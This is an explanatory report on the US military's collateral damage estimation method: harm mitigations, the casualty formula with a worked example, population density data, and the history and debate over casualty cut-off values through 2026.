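If analysts cannot tell how a building is constructed, they can record its type as "unknown" and use an average radius. But an average is too small for the weakest buildings, so the Joint Chiefs want analysts to make every effort to find a reasonable match first. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs explained that the specialists had left a margin for such mistakes in the Level 4 figures by not reducing the radii to account for the blast that the soil or the target's walls would absorb.

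### Five ways to reduce the harm

The Joint Chiefs authorize five kinds of mitigation. Some are compulsory at certain levels, while others depend on the surroundings.

| Mitigation | What it reduces | What it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Delay fuze | Fragments, blast and sometimes heat | Debris from the crater; the strike may be less effective |
| Air burst | Blast, debris and the risk of a shell entering a building | Fragments hitting people outdoors |
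| Direction of attack | Fragments, and harm from weapons that land long or short | Danger to aircrew from air defenses |
| Shielding by buildings, walls or vegetation | Fragments, blast, debris and heat | Nothing directly, but the analyst may overestimate the protection |
| Moving the aimpoint | Fragments, blast and debris | The strike may be less effective |

A delay fuze and an air burst protect people in different places. In the example, a delay fuze would explode the bomb underground and spare people in the market from most of its fragments. An air burst would reduce the blast damage to the house but spread fragments more effectively over the market. The Joint Chiefs recommend air bursts for artillery at Level 4, partly because they assume that civilians will take cover in buildings. If civilians are outdoors, an air burst could increase the harm to them.

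The direction of attack matters because most fragments fly forward from the explosion. A pilot can reduce the risk to a house by attacking parallel to it or away from it. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs also noted that weapons tend to land beyond the aimpoint, and they required an approach direction at Level 4 for all bombs. In 2015, they made the direction optional for guided bombs and single unguided ones, and required it only for groups of unguided bombs. A Level 4 file for a guided bomb that lacks an approach direction is therefore incomplete if the file dates from 2010, but not necessarily if it dates from 2016.

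Enemy air defenses may make the recommended approach too dangerous. Depending on the orders in force, the options are then to ignore the recommendation, select another weapon, attack the target by other means or abort. The Joint Chiefs remind aircrew that having a good reason to avoid the recommended approach does not reduce the effects on the ground.

Shielding relies on existing protection, such as a warehouse between the target and a school. Analysts leave a shielded building out of the Level 5 casualty estimate, so a mistake about one wall can remove everyone behind it from the count. They can judge shielding by eye or use software that the munitions specialists have approved. Common line-of-sight software may not accurately model the effects of the weapon and fuze.

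Moving the aimpoint can take a house out of the hazard area and sometimes allows a larger bomb. Analysts should consider this between Levels 4 and 5. Commanders may also try unlisted techniques, but their staff cannot present an estimate that relies on those alone.

#### What the restrictions cost

According to the Joint Chiefs, the restrictions on the attack increase with each level, and the risk to the mission and friendly forces may increase too. At Level 2 the attack needs a guided weapon, which may be in short supply. By Level 4 it needs a particular warhead that explodes in the right place, and it may also need an approach that takes the aircraft closer to enemy missiles.

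These restrictions can also endanger civilians. If a bomb buries itself beside the rocket store and leaves the rockets intact, the commander may order a second strike, which would put the house in danger again. A larger bomb might have destroyed the store the first time, but it would have had a larger effects radius. The tables give the radius for each option, but choosing between them also requires judging how likely each is to work and how much the target matters.

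The European External Action Service leaves risk to friendly forces out of its estimation method, so commanders have to consider it separately. In the European and French methods, the level of the estimate determines who may authorize the strike. A restriction on the attack that lowers the estimate from high to low can therefore keep the decision with a more junior commander.

### The assumption that civilians are indoors

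The Level 4 radius can be small because analysts assume that civilians are inside buildings, where walls give them some protection from fragments. The main danger is then that the blast will bring down part of the building, so the threshold is based on damage to buildings, although the concern is still injury to people.

The Joint Chiefs justify the assumption that people are indoors by saying that it is hard to predict where people on the move will be. But that difficulty is not evidence that they are indoors. In cases involving human shields or dual-use buildings, analysts must resolve doubt in favor of protection, but at Level 4 they leave people outdoors out of the estimate because their locations are uncertain.

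In the example, the result for the house is low as long as the family is inside. If they are eating dinner in the yard, they are within the 80-meter radius for debris. A careful analyst would want to know whether people there spend their evenings outdoors, which pattern-of-life observations may show.

The assumption does not cover people outdoors whose presence analysts can predict. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs gave rush-hour traffic, a soccer game and a parade as examples. The same principle applied in 2015, and analysts must include such people in a Level 5 estimate.

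Walls give only partial protection, which depends on their material, thickness and number of windows. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that nobody has worked out the effects of debris thrown by the blast, even though operations have shown that it is a significant danger to civilians. A building can therefore meet the Level 4 threshold while the people inside face a risk that the threshold does not measure.

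### What the estimate leaves out

Analysts do not count passers-by whose presence they cannot predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians or people in passing cars. They should still look for gatherings and, where possible, time the strike to avoid them.

It is not always clear whether people's presence in the hazard area is predictable. Suppose a road passes the rocket store, and 160 meters of it are within the hazard area. If 300 cars an hour use the road at 30 kilometers an hour, each is in the area for about 19 seconds, and on average 1.6 cars are there at any moment. An analyst can calculate this average without knowing which cars will be there. The Joint Chiefs exclude cars passing on roads, while the 2009 examples treated rush-hour traffic as predictable. An analyst has to decide when ordinary traffic is regular enough to count.

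The estimate also assumes that the weapon and its guidance work as designed. The error allowance covers the normal scatter of working weapons, but not a bomb that lands hundreds of meters away because its guidance failed. It does not cover unknown delivery errors or an aircrew's decision to change the attack either. Artillery observers may correct the aim by watching where the first shells land. The method does not account for those individual shells, although some will probably miss.

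Secondary explosions happen when a strike sets off something at the target, such as ammunition or fuel. The Joint Chiefs exclude them because nobody can consistently measure or predict them. The 2009 edition did not list this exclusion. The exclusion matters for the rocket store because the 40-meter radius describes only the bomb. If the rockets explode too, the house at 70 meters may be in serious danger, but the result remains Level 4 low.

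The Joint Chiefs tell commanders to stay aware of this added risk. A commander who knows that the building is full of rockets can expect them to explode, so the proportionality judgment has to include the danger to the house even though the collateral damage estimate is low.

An effects radius also does not account for harm caused by the loss of the target itself. CICDE gives the example of a power plant that supplies a hospital. The hospital could lose its electricity even if it were several kilometers outside the hazard area. CICDE wants planners to make a particular effort to estimate such consequences for civilians. The European External Action Service limits its method to the primary effects of the weapon and calls for a separate analysis of the secondary ones.

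## Calculating expected civilian casualties

If no choice of weapon and fuze keeps every civilian place outside the hazard area, the analyst moves to Level 5 and estimates how many civilians the strike will kill or injure. The calculation uses only multiplication and addition, but choosing the inputs is difficult. The rules in this section also come from the 2015 instruction, version B.

Some targets need a Level 5 count whatever the earlier levels show. These include dual-use targets, targets with human shields who did not knowingly volunteer, and targets where the strike would release toxic material or cause a flood. Any target with an outdoor place inside the Level 3 radius also needs one, as with the market in the rocket store example.

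Once a target reaches Level 5, it stays there even if the expected number of casualties is zero. For example, if the only thing at risk is a power line that supplies civilians, and no change to the attack will protect it, the target is rated Level 5 low because no casualties are expected, even though a town may lose its electricity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders that they assume a significant risk of collateral damage whenever they attack a Level 5 target.

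### The formula

The analyst makes this calculation for each place the weapon may affect:

casualties = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

To calculate the affected area, the analyst multiplies the building's length, width and number of floors, then estimates what share of that total lies inside the effects radius, in steps of 5 percent. Counting only one floor of a two-story house therefore halves its casualty figure. The analyst leaves shielded places off the worksheet.

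Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. Analysts look it up in a table that lists about 30 kinds of place, from slum housing to museums, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as a soccer match or a religious festival.

The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the method counts as casualties, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. Outdoor places always get 1.0. For an indoor place, the analyst divides the effects radius in half. The factor is 1.0 if any part of the building is inside the inner half, and 0.25 if the weapon's effects reach the building only in the outer half.

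Dual-use targets also get 1.0. Analysts measure the affected share of the building with the larger Level 3 radius for a surface or air burst, even if the bomb has a delay fuze. The Joint Chiefs do not assume that walls protect people inside the target from fragments. If intelligence staff know how many civilians are in the affected part of the building, analysts use that number instead of the one from the density table.

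The analyst adds up the figures for all the places, then adds any human shields still at risk and any casualties that specialist agencies expect from toxic plumes or floods. The analyst rounds up to the next whole number only after this final sum. A reviewer can check this easily, because rounding up each place separately would give a larger total.

### A worked example

Suppose the target is an enemy command post with no civilians inside, and the smallest suitable bomb has a delay fuze and a Level 4 radius of 40 meters. A concrete house and a concrete school are within that radius. The population densities are invented because the real tables are not public.

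The house has two floors, each 30 by 20 feet, and all 1,200 square feet are inside the radius. Its nearest wall is 15 meters from the aimpoint, so it is in the inner half and the factor is 1.0. The school is a single-story row of classrooms, 25 feet wide and 240 feet long, that extends away from the command post. Its nearest wall is 21 meters from the aimpoint. About a quarter of the building, or 1,500 square feet, is inside the radius. All of that area is in the outer half, so the factor is 0.25.

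| Place | Affected square feet | People per 1,000 sq ft, day | People per 1,000 sq ft, night | Casualty factor | Casualties, day | Casualties, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1,200 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| School | 1,500 | 20 | 0 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 9.9, rounded to 10 | 4.8, rounded to 5 |

The analyst reports both totals and, under the 2015 rules, compares each with the cut-off value for the operation. A night attack looks better because it halves the expected number of casualties, but it doubles the expected harm to the family in the house, who are more likely to be there at night. The formula counts every casualty equally, so it favors the night attack, which shifts risk from the school to the family. Most people would probably agree with that judgment about who should bear the risk.

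The totals can change a great deal if one fact or assumption changes:

| Change to the example | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| Displaced families double the number of people in the house | 13 | 10 |
| Displaced families sleep in the school, as densely as pupils fill it by day | 10 | 13 |
| The school is closed for a holiday | 3 | 5 |
| The school's nearest wall is inside the half-radius | 33 | 5 |
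| The house is mud brick, and the analyst uses its 65-meter radius for the school too | 75 | 5 |

### The jump at half the radius

A difference of little more than a meter in the school's distance from the aimpoint can raise the estimate from 10 to 33. If the school's nearest wall is just under 20 meters away instead of 21, the affected share is still 25 percent after rounding, but the factor rises from 0.25 to 1.0. The school's figure then rises from 7.5 to 30, and the total from 9.9 to 32.4. The actual danger from blast changes gradually with distance, with no sudden change at 20 meters. A small error in the school's recorded position could therefore more than triple the estimate or cut it by more than two-thirds.

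The factor of 1.0 applies to the whole affected area even if only a corner of the building is inside the half-radius. Suppose 200 of the school's 1,500 affected square feet were inside it. Applying 1.0 to those 200 square feet and 0.25 to the rest would give a total of 13, while the official rule gives 33. The official rule is more cautious and simple enough for two analysts to reach the same total independently, but it can't produce a total between 10 and 33.

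In the last row of the table, the analyst uses the weakest building's Level 4 radius for every building. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this may produce a higher casualty estimate. In the example, a 65-meter radius covers about 60 percent of the school, and the nearest classrooms fall inside the half-radius of 32.5 meters. The daytime casualty estimate for the same bomb and buildings rises from 10 to 75. Analysts may also assess each building separately, so a commander needs to know which method produced the estimate.

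For people outdoors, the method can overstate the harm considerably. If 20 market traders are standing just inside the Level 3 radius, the formula counts all 20 as casualties, although at the 10 percent risk that defines the radius, about two would be seriously wounded and others might have lighter wounds. But the formula does not count a shopper who is walking past the market. The estimate as a whole is therefore not necessarily cautious, even though some of its rules are.

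The Joint Chiefs set out the casualty factors without explaining why the lower one is 0.25 rather than, say, 0.2 or 0.4. Whatever the evidence for that number, somebody decided that two values were enough and where to put the boundary between them. An analyst who applies the factors correctly has no say in either decision.

### Where the densities come from

Regional commands are responsible for the density tables and may use several for one country if living conditions vary. Oak Ridge National Laboratory produces the underlying estimates of how many people are in each kind of building by day, by night and during special events. The estimates cover regional, national and subnational levels, and emergency planners have also used them.

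Few schools or shops report how many people they hold per 1,000 square feet, so researchers must estimate it from other facts. Suppose a typical school in the region has 400 pupils, 20 staff and 18,000 square feet of floor space, and 85 percent of the pupils attend on an average day. That makes 360 people, or 20 per 1,000 square feet. If half the pupils attend in the morning and half in the afternoon, the density falls to about 11. For homes, researchers can start with household and dwelling sizes from a census or survey, then subtract the people likely to be at work or school during the day.

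The number of people in a building depends on local customs as well as floor space. *What the People are Within, the Buildings Express Without*, a paper by Oak Ridge researchers, says their greatest challenge is the variety in how people around the world use buildings and the space around them. It also acknowledges that the researchers' own cultural perceptions and biases guide their work. A density based on an ordinary evening indoors may not fit a family that sleeps on the roof in summer or receives dozens of guests during a festival.

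Published figures from other fields offer a rough check. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022), an earthquake-engineering work, uses a daytime peak of 14 people per 1,000 square feet for elementary schools. With 14 instead of 20, the worked example would give 8 casualties by day. The figure of 20 may still be right, because classrooms in a poor or crowded district may hold many more children than those in the engineering model.

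It is also unclear whether the densities describe a full building or a typical one. The Joint Chiefs say the densities reflect standard maximums for the activities in the table, which would make the estimate cautious. Oak Ridge National Laboratory calls its figures estimates of "ambient" occupancy, which suggests the number of people usually present. A commander who mistakes a typical figure for a maximum will think the estimate has a safety margin it lacks.

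The division between day and night creates further errors. Unless a command sets different hours to suit local habits, day begins at morning nautical twilight, when the sun is still 12 degrees below the horizon, and ends at the equivalent point in the evening. The estimate for an attack half an hour before sunrise would therefore use the daytime figures. In the example, the analyst would count the school as full while the children are still at home, and would count only half the people asleep in the house.

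The table has no separate column for weekends or school holidays. The Joint Chiefs ask commands to give special consideration to local customs and religious holidays, but this only works if someone knows about them. The children in Minab were at school on a Saturday morning, when an American analyst might expect a school to be empty.

### Observation and displacement

If troops on the ground or surveillance staff have a more precise estimate of how many people use a building, the analyst should use their figure instead of the table's and record that it comes from pattern-of-life data. The casualty estimate is then valid only while observers keep that information up to date and the target remains positively identified. For example, if a drone crew counts four people in a house and the drone then leaves to watch something else, the analyst can no longer assume that four people are inside.

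This rule can make an estimate much more accurate. Observers may learn that a school has been closed for months, or that 30 people leave a workshop at six every evening. But overhead cameras mainly record people who go in and out. An elderly woman who never leaves the house, or a baby, may not appear in three days of video. Seeing nobody is therefore weak evidence that a building is empty, especially if anyone inside would have reason to stay out of sight.

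The Joint Chiefs want staff to document pattern-of-life data whenever the casualty estimate for a cemetery is zero. The same precaution would make sense for a house, because an estimate of zero excludes the whole building from the casualty total and so needs at least as much evidence as any other estimate.

War can quickly make a density table obsolete. A prewar census may list six people in a house that now shelters three families, while the houses those families left stand empty. Casualty estimates based on the table will then be too high in one district and too low in another. These errors might cancel out across the whole country, but not for a particular strike. They are likely to be worst where displaced people have gathered, so the estimate may be too low in the places where a bomb would harm the most people.

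Displacement can also reverse the advice about timing. In the worked example, the school is empty at night, so the commander has a good reason to wait until dark. If displaced families sleep in the classrooms, the night figure rises from 5 to 13, above the day figure. The building and its function code in the database could stay the same, and a recent satellite image might show no sign of the families except some laundry in the yard.

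The number of people in tents is particularly hard to estimate. When staff cannot establish the pattern of life in a group of tents, the Joint Chiefs tell them to use the density for poor rural or village housing. At the example's density of 4 people per 1,000 square feet, ten tents of 200 square feet each would hold 8 people. If a family of five lives in each tent, the true number is 50. Tents count as outdoor places, so the casualty factor is 1.0 and does not reduce the error in the estimate.

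The Joint Chiefs limit the age of the imagery used in an estimate, but they set no age limit for the population density data used in the Level 5 procedure. Their blank density table has a space for the region where it is valid but none for a date. A reviewer should therefore ask when the population data were collected and how the neighborhood has changed since.

### Deaths and injuries in one figure

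The casualty estimate does not separate deaths from injuries. In the fourth of their five questions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2009) asked how many civilians would be "injured or killed". In 2015 they changed this to "casualties", which their glossary defines as people who are dead, missing, ill or injured. The definition comes from military medicine and describes people "lost to the organization", which suits a unit counting its own troops better than a forecast of civilian casualties.

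An estimate of ten casualties could mean ten deaths, ten broken arms or any mixture of the two. It is also unclear how badly hurt someone must be to count, because the effects radii depend on wounds that need treatment at a medical facility, while the definition of a casualty sets no minimum severity.

A commander may reasonably think that ten deaths are much worse than ten injuries, but the estimate does not separate the two. Staff cannot fix this by assuming a constant ratio of deaths to injuries, because the ratio varies with the circumstances. People under a collapsed concrete roof are more likely to die than people hit by broken glass, and survival also depends on whether there is a working hospital nearby.

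Combining deaths and injuries in one figure also complicates later review. If the estimate was 10 and investigators find four dead, the forecast may have been too high, or it may have been right and six other people were injured. Investigators have to count the wounded before they can tell. They should also be wary of press statements that present the estimate as expected deaths.

### Why the result is not a casualty count

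The Joint Chiefs write that it is critical never to portray a Level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". They explain that nobody can predict exactly which civilians will be present, and that the population densities are only as good as the available knowledge of the region and its culture. Yet the standard format gives one whole number each for day, night and any special event, with no range, so staff have to explain the uncertainty separately. Oak Ridge's system can express a density as a range of likely values, but the worksheet has room for only one value.

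A single number also doesn't show how much the outcome could vary. By day, the affected part of the school holds 30 people, so a factor of 0.25 gives 7.5 expected casualties. If each person had an independent 25 percent chance of being hurt, the number of casualties there would usually be between 3 and 12. But the people are under the same roof, so their risks are linked. If the roof had a 25 percent chance of collapsing and injuring everyone, the expected number would still be 7.5, but on average three strikes in four would hurt nobody in the school and one in four would hurt all 30.

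The average is 7.5 in both cases, and the worksheet would look the same. But a commander might accept the first risk and refuse the second, or at least want to know which one applied. The Joint Chiefs define the factor as the fraction of people likely to become casualties, which fits the first case better. However, they describe the main danger indoors as injury from damage to the building, which people in one room are likely to suffer together, as in the second case.

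The total does not show who is at risk, either. In the example, three-quarters of the daytime figure comes from the school, so most of the expected casualties are children, but ten expected casualties among factory workers would give the same total. The figure also excludes the loss of the classrooms and the family's home, although the proportionality rule covers damage to civilian property as well as death and injury.

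Two estimates of 10 casualties may also differ greatly in reliability. One could be based on several days of observation and a recent count of the people in each building, and the other on a prewar census, a guess at the number of floors and a wall that is one meter outside the half-radius. The commander can tell them apart by asking the analyst for the worksheet, the source of each density and the single change that would alter the total most.

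## Casualty cut-off values and what they decide in advance

Under version B of the instruction, issued in 2015, the analyst finished Level 5 by comparing the casualty estimate with the cut-off value, the preset number above which a strike needed higher approval. The Pentagon dropped cut-off values in 2018, so this procedure applies only to earlier strikes.

The rules of engagement for each operation set the casualty cut-off value. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president or the secretary of defense normally decided it, and a regional commander could set one if they had given no guidance. Whoever chose the value did so before anyone had estimated the casualties from a particular strike.

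### Comparing the estimate with the cut-off

The result was low if any of the estimates for day, night or a special event was at or below the cut-off. A commander could then approve the strike, but only for the times when the estimate met that condition. If every estimate exceeded the cut-off, the result was high, and the secretary of defense or the president had to approve the strike unless they had delegated that authority.

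The command post example in the previous section gave 10 expected casualties by day and 5 by night. If displaced families are sleeping in the school, the night figure rises to 13. The table shows the result for each case under four possible cut-offs.

| Cut-off | 10 by day, 5 by night | With displaced families: 10 by day, 13 by night |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low at any time | Low at any time |
| 10 | Low at any time | Low, day attack only |
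| 5 | Low, night attack only | High |
| 4 | High | High |

With a cut-off of 5, the analyst would add "Night attack only" to the result, and the commander could approve the strike without asking anyone. With a cut-off of 4, even the night figure would be too high, and the decision would go to Washington, although the bomb, the buildings and the people at risk are the same.

A night casualty estimate of 5 passes a cut-off of 5 because the Joint Chiefs allow estimates equal to the cut-off. One sentence in their instruction uses "below", but the next sentence and the flow chart use "less than or equal to".

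The last column shows how a timing restriction can go wrong. With a cut-off of 5, an analyst who doesn't know about the displaced families would recommend a night attack, although the correct result is high at any hour.

US forces could still accept some risk to civilians under a cut-off of zero. Analysts round up, so even an estimate of 0.3 becomes 1 and exceeds the cut-off. But a strike rated low at any of the first four levels usually had no casualty estimate to compare with the cut-off, even though some risk remained.

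The limit also applied to one target at a time. Major R. Scott Adams (2017) describes it as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties per target that a decision maker could accept on his or her own authority. Under a cut-off of 5, a commander could approve 40 strikes with 5 expected casualties each, or 200 in total, without needing higher approval for any of them.

### Why a cut-off is not the proportionality rule

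A cut-off covers only the civilian harm, so the commander still has to weigh that harm against the military advantage.

Suppose the cut-off is 5 and the enemy has moved most of its staff and radios out of the command post. The night attack is still rated low, with 5 expected casualties, but killing or injuring a family to destroy a nearly empty building may well be excessive. Suppose instead that the cut-off is 4 and officers in the post are directing rocket fire at a crowded town. The attack is then rated high, but the secretary of defense might lawfully approve it because stopping the rockets is a far greater military advantage.

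A result within the cut-off does not show that the commander has met the duty to take precautions either. With a cut-off of 10, the attack is rated low at any time, so the method adds no timing restriction. But if the command post will still be there after dark and a night attack would work just as well, the duty to minimize civilian harm would normally require the commander to wait.

Under the same proportionality rule, the same number of expected civilian casualties could require approval at different levels in different wars. The law professor Gregory McNeal, in *Guest Post*, describes the rules of engagement for pre-planned strikes in Iraq around 2005 and in Afghanistan around 2010. In Iraq, a commander could approve a strike unless planners expected 30 or more civilian casualties, in which case it went to the secretary of defense or higher. In Afghanistan, one expected civilian casualty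 was enough to require that higher approval, although McNeal notes reports that the secretary later delegated this authority to the head of US Central Command.

Governments may have good reasons to set a cut-off well below what the law would allow. The Joint Chiefs cite the concerns of foreign partners as one reason. Civilian deaths can also strengthen the enemy. ProPublica cites the "insurgent math" of Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan and estimated that each innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies. Tolerance for civilian deaths can differ between armies. *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (Lattimer, 2023) put Israel's at multiples of what the US accepted in the war against the Islamic State.

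The Joint Chiefs do not always separate the casualty cut-off from the proportionality test. When they return to their fifth question in the Level 5 instructions, they ask only whether a higher level of command must decide, not whether the harm would be excessive. They restate the proportionality rule on the same page, so a careful reader would not think the cut-off had replaced it. But a commander who uses Level 5 as a checklist could compare the casualty estimate with the cut-off and believe that this answered the fifth question.

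### Why commanders wanted a number

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, told Defense Daily how the cut-off began. Before September 2001, he said, commanders did not discuss a numerical limit as such. The regional commander usually judged proportionality, though sometimes a pilot or a tank crew did. Armed drones changed this because people far from the battlefield could watch the same video as the commander, often with enough time to object.

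On October 7, 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, an armed CIA Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. Gersten ran the Predator operations cell under Chuck Wald, the general commanding Central Command's air forces. As Gersten tells it, Wald was about to order a strike when a lawyer at the command's Florida headquarters objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten said they were bodyguards and that his team had been watching for three days. The lawyer replied that Gersten could not prove it. Wald held fire, Omar drove away and the drone crew lost him. Afghan officials said in 2015 that Omar had died of tuberculosis two years earlier.

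A cut-off value could not have resolved the disagreement about who the four people were, but it could have made the answer less important. If Wald had already had authority to accept six civilian casualties, he could have counted all four people as civilians and still been within his limit.

According to Gersten, Central Command held a conference several months later to create a set of such numbers, mainly to stop lawyers and others from second-guessing commanders. He imagined how Wald might have used a cut-off value, which the military abbreviates as NCV: "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in." The commander would also know from the number how much civilian harm the president and senior officers were prepared to tolerate.

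This is one participant's recollection, about 20 years later, and he plainly thought the lawyer was wrong, but it is still useful evidence about motive. In Gersten's account, commanders wanted cut-offs to protect them from interference, whereas many later supporters valued cut-offs as a restraint on commanders.

### From 30 to zero

Defense Daily reports that the conference led to a limit of 30 civilian casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the term "cut-off value" was in use by 2011. The value for most targets was zero during much of Barack Obama's presidency, until the administration relaxed the rules of engagement at the end of 2016.

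The cut-off could depend on the target. Gersten said that Osama bin Laden would have had a cut-off of 30, while a low-level commander typically had one of zero. Varying the cut-off this way takes rough account of military advantage, which brings it somewhat closer to a proportionality judgment. But a person's rank is a poor guide to the value of a particular strike. A low-level commander may be about to lead an attack, or may have been in hiding for months with no contact with other fighters.

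Gersten was deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the US-led task force fighting the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. If he expected a strike to exceed the cut-off, he asked Sean MacFarland, who led the task force. Eventually MacFarland told him to call Central Command directly. Gersten said he sometimes woke its head, Lloyd Austin, to ask for authority to accept 15 casualties, and that Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100".

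In these urgent cases, the cut-off changed who took part in the decision but apparently not the result. The officer's request went up two levels, and the judgment came straight back to him. Austin may have trusted an experienced subordinate who asked only when he had a strong case, but a superior who always agrees is a weak check. Gersten said that when there was time for discussion, it could take hours.

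### The argument over removal

Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that the department removed cut-offs "because we did not find them to be either effective or useful". The Pentagon also described their removal as one of the lessons of the campaign against the Islamic State.

Howard did not say how the cut-offs had been ineffective. They might have failed to protect civilians, settle arguments with lawyers or get decisions made in time, and each failure would call for a different remedy. He also told the newspaper that it was generally not practical to produce statistics on whether a particular estimation tool reduced civilian casualties. If so, it is hard to see how the department could have measured the effect of cut-offs, which were used alongside the same tools in the same operations.

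Gersten objected that a fixed number doesn't reflect the confusion and split-second timing of war, and that commanders train throughout their careers to make these decisions and live with the consequences. His calls to Austin support this view, since both men relied on the commander's judgment whenever the number constrained them.

David Deptula, a retired general who ran the air operations center in the opening phase of the Afghan war, objected to the zero cut-off in particular, pointing out that it went far beyond what international law requires. He thought it prolonged the campaign and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He also argued that a law against any strike expected to kill civilians would encourage fighters to surround themselves with civilians.

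A higher authority could still approve a strike under a cut-off of zero, so the cut-off was not such a ban. But if approval took hours and the target was about to leave, the cut-off could have the same effect in practice. Deptula offered no figures to show whether the delays caused more civilian deaths than they prevented.

Sarah Holewinski, then director of Human Rights Watch's Washington office and a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended cut-offs as a "forcing mechanism". She argued that before a campaign begins, someone has to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable, and that a number makes this discussion hard to avoid. Her argument does not depend on what happens during each request for approval, because even if Austin never refused Gersten, someone senior had to decide beforehand whether the limit should be 30 or zero.

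Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to better outcomes for civilians. He argued that commanders who rely on air power need an outside check because they have little contact with the people below. When senior leaders set a cut-off of 1 or 5, they also send a clear message to all their subordinates.

The evidence that looser rules caused more casualties is hard to judge. The rules became looser at the end of 2016, and ProPublica lists three US attacks in one week of March 2017 that killed around 50 people at a mosque in Syria, 40 in a school full of displaced families and more than 100 in a building in Mosul. That sequence fits Woods's argument, but the fighting was also moving into crowded cities, where casualties would probably have risen under any cut-off. The general who approved the Mosul strike did not know that the building held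 more than 100 civilians, according to documents that Defense Daily describes. A lower cut-off could not have stopped him if the estimate left those civilians out.

Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who later advised the Dutch civilian protection group PAX, thought cut-offs served little purpose for a similar reason, since a limit on expected deaths is of little use if nobody can trust the estimate. He said that when he worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, his team used historical census figures that he was sure were very old. He preferred a broader approach that included training, specialist staff to plan for civilian protection, investigations after strikes and changes to tactics. In 2021 he believed the US military had already moved from cut-offs to this approach.

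Garlasco's criticism is strong against treating a cut-off as a precise limit on deaths, but weaker against using one to decide which strikes should get further review, because even a rough estimate can separate a strike likely to harm nobody from one that may harm dozens. The Pentagon could also have kept the cut-off while improving the estimate.

### Can a limit become permission?

A commander with authority to accept up to 15 casualties may treat 15 as an allowance. Staff might stop looking for a smaller bomb once the estimate falls to 14, or assume that a strike within the limit has already passed the legal test. Gersten's imagined exchange about Mullah Omar shows how easily this could happen. Wald compares four with six and is ready to fire, with no mention of what killing Omar would achieve. The military advantage was obvious in that case, but comparing only those two numbers would lead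 to the same decision for a minor target.

Gersten said that the cut-off value would stop lawyers from objecting and so let the commander judge proportionality. He did not intend it to replace that judgment. But a lawyer who must stop objecting because the estimate is within the limit can no longer warn that the harm is excessive anyway.

The danger also depends on how high the cut-off is. Woods acknowledged that a higher cut-off gives commanders more latitude and raises the risk to civilians. A limit of 30 allows strikes with many expected civilian casualties to go ahead without senior review, while a limit of zero allows none. The objection is therefore a better argument for low cut-offs than for having no cut-offs.

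Without a written cut-off value, commanders still form an idea of how many civilian casualties their superiors will accept, based on past approvals, speeches and the treatment of officers whose strikes go wrong. A written limit at least lets a lawyer, an inspector or a later investigator see what the leadership had agreed to. The orders could require a written explanation of the military advantage for every strike expected to cause civilian casualties, including those within the limit, so that staff do not read the limit as permission.

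### Thresholds in 2025 and 2026

No numerical casualty threshold for US operations in 2025 or 2026 is public, but one may exist. Although the Joint Chiefs removed the number from the standard method, the president, the secretary of defense or a regional commander could still put one in the rules of engagement for a particular operation. Analysts still learn to estimate casualties, so some rule presumably determines who may approve a strike after they make an estimate, but that rule may not contain a fixed number.

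In 2021, Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon had not yet decided whether to bring back cut-offs or adopt an alternative without numbers. In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a broad program called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on it, and their tasks included mapping where civilians were before an attack and investigating reports of harm afterward. This work was close to what Garlasco had wanted in place of cut-offs.

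The second Trump administration then dismantled most of the program. Former staff told ProPublica in March 2026 that about 90 percent of it was gone. Central Command's team of ten had shrunk to one person, although the command refilled a handful of posts for the war with Iran. Critics had argued that the laws of war and targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could discourage commanders from acting quickly. In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the Pentagon might partly restore the program after US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants.

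Current and former national security officials also told ProPublica that the administration had "lowered the authorization level for lethal force" and widened the categories of people and places that forces may attack. Lowering that level lets more junior officers approve strikes, so fewer decisions would reach senior leaders, much as if a cut-off had been raised. ProPublica does not say how many expected casualties, if any, would still require higher approval.

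Public statements point toward fewer restrictions but give no casualty cut-off value. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has dismissed what he calls "stupid rules of engagement". The Washington Examiner's *'No stupid rules of engagement' for US* quotes a supportive view that it is good to "constrain the warfighter as little as possible". Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) responds that rules of engagement must always comply with the laws of war. A secretary can therefore raise or abolish a casualty threshold, but cannot lawfully authorize a strike whose expected harm would be excessive.

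Human Rights Watch's *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran* (2026) suggests that reports of several strikes on places where families gather could reflect bad intelligence, poor targeting decisions or a higher accepted level of risk to civilians. The strike on the school in Minab is weak evidence of a higher accepted risk, because if the data labeled the school as a military target, as reported, any estimate compared with a threshold would have left out the children.

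## Where calculation ends and proportionality judgment begins

A commander who receives an estimate of ten civilian casualties has to decide whether ten would be excessive. By then, other people have made choices that affect the number, such as how much risk to a bystander is acceptable and which people to count. More weapons tests or better intelligence could correct some parts of the estimate, but no test could prove the parts that depend on values right.

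The table sorts the main steps of the 2015 method (version B) into four kinds. Physics covers measurable facts about weapons and distances. An uncertain forecast is a belief about the target or the people near it that staff cannot fully check before the strike. A policy choice is a rule that someone sets in advance for many strikes. Moral weighing means comparing harm to some people with a benefit or danger to others.

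| Step | Kind | What could settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the distance from the aimpoint to a house | Physics | Better imagery |
| Working out how far fragments and blast reach | Physics | More weapons tests |
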